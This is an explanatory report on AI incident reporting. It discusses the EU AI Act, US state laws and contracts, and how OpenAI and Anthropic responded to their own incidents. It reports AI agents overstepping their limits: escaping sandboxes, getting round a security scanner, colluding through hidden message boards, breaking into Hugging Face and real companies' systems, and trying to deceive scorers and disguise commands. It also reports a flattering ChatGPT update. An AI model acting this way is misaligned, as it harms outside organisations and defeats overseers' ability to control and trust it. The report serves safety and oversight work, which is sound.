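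The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes separate grades from a panel of experts in its *AI Safety Index*. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−. OpenAI stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C. These grades cover whole frameworks, so they don't show whether any company has become better at incorporating risks found after release. The July edition also reports that all four companies have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. Such a pause would be the strongest interim restriction on a frontier model, and these companies now have more freedom not to impose it.

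## How frontier developers recognised new hazards in their own incidents

Besides their safety frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they responded when their models misbehaved in ways their tests had missed. The incidents involve users in distress, a model that flattered its users, and AI agents that acted outside their permitted scope.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

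In late April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

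Before OpenAI released the update, the company's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no other check raised a concern. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

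Approval ratings are a poor check for this hazard because users often enjoy being flattered. Unlike the carer who thanks an assistant for a mistranslated leaflet without noticing the error, a flattered user may reward the fault itself. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act, but it had no test for whether they followed the rule.

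OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it knew from usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick partly because the old model was still available.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and made behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. This commitment addresses the actual failure, which was that the company went ahead despite what testers had noticed. But OpenAI published no pass mark for sycophancy and no rule for deciding what to do when testers' concerns conflict with the metrics. Next time, testers will probably again have only a vague worry while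 the metrics look good. Holding the release until someone has turned that worry into a test would help.

### Distress and emotional reliance in ChatGPT

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. In hazard log terms, this was a change in the context of use. The company was researching emotional reliance but did not yet test for it before releases.

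In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Short tests can't detect this kind of fault, just as a short run could not reveal the Patriot's clock error.

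OpenAI had also released GPT-5 in August. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company was still working on better benchmarks for distress at the time. OpenAI updated the model on 3 October and published its results on 27 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, which reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent.

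The table's usage figures come from *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (The Star, 2025) and *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025). The test scores come from *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* (The Decoder). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

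| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Test answers that followed OpenAI's rules, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% (about 560,000 people) | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (about 1.2 million) | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Similar to 0.15% | 50%, then 97% |

The usage figures measure exposure, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or whether it made anyone's distress worse. Small errors can also distort estimates of rare cases. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania, the false cases alone would exceed the 0.07 percent it reported in total.

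OpenAI tested the model on unusually difficult conversations, against rules it had written itself. The closest thing to an outside check was a review of more than 1,800 answers by external experts, who found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This improvement is smaller than the headline figure, though the two may use different comparisons.

OpenAI also claims that the updated model is more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. What this means depends on whether reliability was measured per conversation or per reply. If each reply were 95 percent reliable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would have only about a 36 percent chance of containing no bad ones.

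According to heise's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI will cover psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional dependence in future safety tests. The announcement came five months after OpenAI's post on sycophancy had mentioned emotional over-reliance as a concern, and a major model came out in between. OpenAI's design goals may also have contributed to these problems, since The Decoder notes that the company had earlier pushed to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

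Tests of single replies still miss danger that develops slowly. OpenAI later tried giving the model "safety summaries" to help it recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, and called this a difficult, long-term challenge. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet emotional reliance.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew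 the post, but other people had already used the idea in their own work.

In another case, the model got around a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI had designed its controls to approve or refuse individual actions. It concluded that a series of acceptable-looking steps could still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

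In one of the missed cases, a command would have ended every process the model could control on one machine if it had not timed out. "Low severity" may be a fair description, because the damage would have stayed on that machine, but an analyst following NASA's procedure would also ask what the same command could do on a more important machine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

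The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. To measure what a model can do, OpenAI runs such tests without the safeguards it gives customers and relies on sandboxes to contain the model. It intended these agents to work separately and without internet access. However, they could still get software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet, and they escaped through this service. OpenAI describes the sequence of events in its technical report.

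| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the package service | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the notes and the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the network | Responders trace this to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
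| 4–5 July | Agents overload the service; responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it | They take it offline, repair it and resume testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and regain internet access | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face |

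Eight weeks passed before the first internet access was recognised as part of something dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The staff who saw the notes in May and June understood part of the problem, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know what the message board meant. People at Davis-Besse also recognised each sign but not what the signs meant together.

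The July repair also shows how a repair differs from a corrective action. OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the message board. But the agents still had the same reasons to look for another route, and they found one the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies one of those reasons. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both habits had grown during training.

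OpenAI has changed several of its assumptions about isolation. It now treats any shared service as a possible route to the internet, expects agents to find unknown flaws, and wants at least two independent barriers around risky work. It no longer relies on a single successful test of a sandbox, and is developing tools that use its own models to continually attack its defences.

The developer stopped all use of the main model involved in the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitors must now read the agents' written reasoning during any tool-using training or evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the more capable Astra models, this applies whenever they use tools.

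OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The time limit is probably short enough, since the agents needed three days to get from the new message board to Hugging Face. The more important change is that someone now has to justify continuing after such an alert, whereas on 27 June someone had to justify stopping the test.

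### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

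OpenAI and METR also explained the agents' motive differently. OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary motive. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many already had the correct answer but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. The motive affects which fix would work. Hiding the solutions better would help against theft, but an agent that had an impossible task and wanted to fool the scorer would keep looking for a way to do it.

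OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR dates the formal scope from 26 June, but virtually all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in training and OpenAI's own response, so nobody independent has published an examination of why the warnings in May and June led to nothing, which is the part of the incident that matters most for updating a hazard analysis.

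METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators stated at the top that no redaction had affected their conclusions except where noted. They also admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and said these agents were often unreliable.

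### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, much as device makers have to learn from similar products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

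The six runs made up three incidents, all in test environments supplied by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

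The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and a reviewer who read one run in ten would have missed all six bad runs more than half the time.

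At first, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. These failures need a further remedy, because disconnecting the machines corrects only the operational failure.

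Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training so that models would not learn to evade it.

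It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- Testers should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution.
- They should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement of fact ("You do not have internet access") may be wrong.
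- They should monitor the model continuously and end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

The second rule addresses the impossible tasks that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to check what a model does when it can't succeed honestly.

Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its sandbox. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't show how much cheating contributed to the three incidents, and Anthropic says it doesn't consider cheating the only cause.

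### Whether reporting should begin at deployment

The agent incidents all happened in testing or internal use, so a reporting rule that applied only from public release would have missed them, even though they harmed outsiders. The OECD's incident monitor did include Anthropic's test failures (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026).

An agent with internet access can harm outsiders as early as its first day of training, so public release is too late to start updating its hazard analysis. That starting point is reasonable for products that can't hurt outsiders before release, such as heated blankets. The laboratory version of an agent may also be more dangerous than the one on sale. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its customer setup made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic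 says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

Other fields already collect failures earlier, during testing, as the US Navy does for equipment and California does for driverless cars. But reporting every failure in an AI test would produce far too many reports, since many tests exist to provoke failures, and it might discourage companies from testing thoroughly. A better rule would require a company to report any event in which a model reached people or systems outside the test, or defeated a barrier meant to prevent that, whether or not anyone was harmed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access of 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack.

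### Which signals came first

| Incident | What the company had assumed | First sign | Time until the company recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Users' approval indicates a good update | Testers' unease before release | About 3 days after release began |
| Distress in ChatGPT | Safeguards hold in long conversations | Research on emotional reliance | Known by May 2025; new tests in October |
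| OpenAI's long-running model | Checking single actions is enough | Monitoring of internal use | Not published |
| Hugging Face attack | Sandboxes keep agents separate and offline | An internal team's observation in May | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's test runs | The test machines were offline | OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |

Developers recognised a hazard most quickly after releasing a model to a very large number of people, who complained at once. Wide release is not the best detector, though, because those people were already using the faulty model. OpenAI's monitoring of the long-running model worked better because it found the problem while few people had access. Monitoring failed in the other agent incidents mainly because the companies had not applied it to those test runs or had not acted on its alerts.

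Outsiders found problems that the companies' own systems had missed. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Raine family's lawsuit drew attention to a conversation that had allegedly gone wrong over months, a gradual change that a check on single replies could easily miss.

Most of these hazards were already known. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to studies of emotional use of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Anthropic had described both of its alignment failures in earlier documents about its models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had listed sandbox escapes among the ways agents exceed their permitted scope. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible.

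The companies could have found these hazards by reading their own research and their suppliers' documentation. They lacked a step that entered each known hazard in the hazard log with a test, or at least marked it "untested". Even with that step, they would not have foreseen everything, because someone who knows that an agent may leave its sandbox may still not expect 700 agents to cooperate. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is a personal account by one of the attack's outside investigators, who was surprised even though her organisation had been studying such escapes for months.

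### How far to trust a company's own post-mortem

Early accounts of an incident change, often in ways that affect what needs correcting. OpenAI first attributed the sycophantic update to too much focus on short-term feedback, an explanation Willison (2025) criticised as "relatively thin". A second account a few days later, which he welcomed, described the testers' doubts and the decision to release anyway. An engineer relying only on the first account would have adjusted the training signals and left the release process unchanged. OpenAI handled this well in its first notice about Hugging Face by adding dated updates to the original page, which lets readers see when its understanding changed (OpenAI, 2026).

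Claims about what would have happened are harder to check. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor's success on that incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

The agents' records are also imperfect evidence. METR found that in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised which commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors receive. The two statements may concern different logs, but an investigator would need access to both sets of logs to check.

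Companies also choose which incidents to investigate and publish, so these accounts can't show how often such incidents happen or how many companies have never searched their records. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them, and it urged other developers to do the same.

The most credible parts of a post-mortem are the admissions that embarrass the company, such as OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which it had little to gain by inventing. Reassurances, such as OpenAI's statement that the attack did not affect its customers' data, deserve less weight until someone else has checked them. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it did so through experts retained to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike's work does not replace a published independent report.

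A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have the NTSB's access and editorial independence, by law if necessary for severe incidents. That would have allowed someone to interview the on-call staff about 27 June, but it would take time to set up, whereas METR obtained its access within about ten days of the first disclosure because OpenAI volunteered it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants independent investigations of such incidents. On 28 July, METR outlined the questions outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. On 30 September, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and on how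 to anticipate others.

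## Getting incident information from deployers to model providers

OpenAI could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because it ran the agents, kept their records and controlled the models. Most organisations use a language model through another company's product, so different organisations see the harm, hold the records and control the model.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a program that uses a model provider's language model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. A doctor notes that a patient should take a blood thinner for 30 days after an operation, but the letter leaves out the end date, and the patient's family doctor keeps renewing the prescription. Three months later the patient has a serious bleed and goes to a different hospital. The provider had recently updated the model, and the new version leaves out details more often than the old one.

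### Where the report gets lost

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What may stop it telling the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor and treating hospital | The bleed and the letter | The patient's treatment | They don't know that AI wrote the letter, and have nowhere to report it |
| Discharging hospital | The doctor's notes and the letter | How staff check letters | Patient confidentiality, fear of a lawsuit |
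| Application company | The prompt, the output and the model version | The prompt, automatic checks, the choice of model | Its contract with the hospital, fear of losing customers |
| Model provider | Requests from many companies | The model | It may have deleted the text, and can't see which answers led to harm |

Hospitals have good reasons to want a zero-retention contract, under which the model provider doesn't store the notes or the letter after answering. But the application company then holds the only full record, and the provider can't search its own traffic for similar letters.

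The provider also needs reports from many hospitals to see a pattern. Suppose the old model left out an end date in 1 letter in 20,000 and the new one does so in 1 in 10,000. A hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year would go from about one case a year to two, which could easily be chance. A hundred such hospitals together would go from about 8 cases a month to about 17. At the old rate, the probability of 17 or more cases in a month would be only about 0.5 percent, so the pooled reports could reveal the increase within weeks. If hospitals passed on only one case in ten, the provider would receive fewer than two reports a month even after the update and would probably not notice the change.

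### What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, the application company is the provider of an AI system, the hospital is a deployer, and the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Most of the Act's incident rules cover only high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For a high-risk system, incident information should move in four steps.

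1. The hospital monitors. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.
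2. The company collects. Article 72 requires the provider to gather and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
3. The company reports. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.
4. The company revises its risk analysis. Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate further risks that the monitoring data reveal, which amounts to reopening the hazard log.

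A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an explainer for Polish businesses, the harm can come through a person who acts on the system's output. A family doctor who relies on a faulty letter would be such a person.

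The rules on what triggers a report, incomplete first reports and preserving evidence closely follow those for medical devices. The outer time limit for reporting can run from the day the hospital becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week to tell the company leaves it a week less to report. A company that rents its model can't promise to preserve the evidence unless the provider agrees to keep the old version available.

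The deadlines depend on the harm. The last column gives the deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models, from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Event | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
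| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it can hardly apply before the rules that define a high-risk system do.

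The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission issued only a draft, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It appears not to have published a final version by October 2026. Companies need one because the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025).

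### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance, sets the deadlines in the table. Signatories also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

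The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds them in three of the Code's measures. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks, and they may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after one. The Code therefore asks frontier developers to update their hazard analyses with field evidence, though only for very large-scale risks.

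The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and three cases have already tested the reporting duty. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German programmers' wiki as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed.

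In the second case, OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

The attack on Hugging Face is the third. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but thinks future incidents may not be. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the EU AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2 exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may explain the disagreement.

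The provider could learn about these cases relatively easily because its own agents were involved. In the hospital case, the provider has a duty to report but may never learn that a reportable incident occurred.

### The links that no duty covers

| From | To | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor or treating hospital | Discharging hospital | None in the AI Act |
| Discharging hospital | Application company | Article 26(5), if the program is high-risk |
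| Application company | National authority | Article 73, if the program is high-risk; medical device law, if it is a device |
| Application company | Model provider | None |
| Model provider | AI Office | Article 55, if the model has systemic risk and the provider learns of the incident |
| Model provider | Other application companies | Only a general duty to keep its documentation up to date |

The AI Act's reporting duties depend on how the discharge-letter program is classified. A program that only rewrites a doctor's notes may be neither a medical device nor on the list of high-risk uses. In that case Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 don't apply, and the hospital and the company have no duty under the Act to report the bleed.

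If the program also recommended doses, it would probably be a medical device and, if it needed outside certification, a high-risk system. The company would then report the bleed under medical device law, because for such devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. That report would go to the national authority and might not reach the model provider.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the company and the supplier of its model, but the agreement is meant to get information from the supplier to the company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this relationship with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that companies building on a model receive only a high-level subset of the documentation that regulators can see, and that trade secrets can reduce it further. The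 company remains legally responsible for a system whose main component it can't inspect.

Security law is stricter about components. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of digital products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, and adds that manufacturers must inform affected users. From December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the component's maker. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a fault such as a model dropping end dates, although one would fill the most important gap.

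### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

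- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

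New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law would cover the patient's bleed, and neither requires the hospital or the application company to report anything. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count in California only as deception that raised catastrophic risk. But California must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. This could help an outsider who notices a rogue agent, but not a doctor who receives a strange discharge letter.

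### What past incidents show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of such duties in real incidents. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other poor fits, which left 480. They then searched published accounts of these incidents for keywords suggesting monitoring, reporting, recalls and similar actions. They compared the results with provisions of the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

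In 77.1 percent of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. They found no evidence of a report in 82.9 percent of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 relevant. Organisations recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5 percent of cases, but mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought 456 of the incidents to light, while the organisations' own monitoring revealed only 24.

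These figures don't show how many companies would have broken the law. Article 73 did not apply when the incidents happened, and a company can report to an authority without press coverage. The 77.1 percent figure also covers all 480 incidents, although Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems. To count the incidents that would trigger a duty, someone would have to classify each system and the severity of each harm by hand.

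Mumtaz and colleagues also stress that incidents organisations detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for the others. They warn that the first group has only 24 incidents and that well-run organisations may do better at everything. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection as one of the signs of compliance, so much of the gap may come from the scoring.

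The count of 24 is more useful, though the database depends on public reports, so it will miss most incidents that companies found and fixed quietly. In the failures that became public, outsiders nearly always saw the harm first, as they do at the start of the invented case.

### Ways to pass the information on

The application company can start with its contracts. Its contract with the hospital could let it send the model provider a short extract without the patient's details. Its contract with the provider could require the provider to answer incident reports by a deadline, give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available for, say, 90 days. Punzi and colleagues mention sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law and template clauses drafted for public buyers. The AI Act also encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms, but the Office had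 published none when they wrote. A small company will usually have to accept a large provider's standard terms, so official terms would help it more than advice on negotiating.

Shared identifiers make such a report useful. If the provider attaches a number to every answer and the company stores it with the letter, the company can quote the number later, and the provider could use it to look up the model version and the server, as long as it keeps those technical records after deleting the text. This would have helped with Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, when the server type mattered more than the conversation. Cybersecurity also has public numbers for known vulnerabilities, so everyone affected can tell they are discussing the same one. Numbering model failures this way is harder, because two missing end dates may have different causes, and nobody knows that until someone investigates.

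With a common format, authorities could combine reports from different countries and industries. The Commission wants its template to align with the OECD's reporting framework. A form for regulators naturally focuses on the harm and the people affected, but it should also include the details engineers need: the exact configuration, the number of replays and how often the failure appeared.

Coordinated flaw disclosure suits outside researchers. In computer security, the finder tells the maker privately, gives it time to correct the flaw, and then publishes. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that a flaw in one model can also affect rival models and the companies that build on the flawed model. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so reports have to reach all the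 affected companies. They suggest the same channels could carry reports of harm. They also describe how some developers' terms of use threaten researchers with bans for testing safety, which led more than 350 researchers and advocates to call for legal protection in 2024.

A confidential body could collect reports that people don't want to send under their own names, as NASA does for pilots. A nurse who had signed a faulty letter without reading it could report it there. The body would remove the names and describe the failure to the model provider and to other companies using the model. Anonymity would be difficult where only one company sells a given kind of program, since the description would identify it. Regulators would also need to promise, as the FAA does, not to penalise honest mistakes.

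For the discharge letters, contract terms and request numbers are the best place to start, because the two companies can adopt them without a new law. They won't help the treating hospital, which has no contract with either company. The simplest remedy for the hospital is a line at the bottom of each letter saying that AI drafted it and where to report an error.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

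The first argument for mandatory reporting is that a company reporting a failure bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and their customers. Bommasani and colleagues add that mandatory reporting requires little of a company until something goes wrong, and that it lets regulators learn about harms nobody listed in advance.

Opponents of mandatory reporting can point to poor compliance where it already exists, such as the late and vague device reports in the United States. Reporting also costs money, partly because somebody has to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to the US government will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed this.

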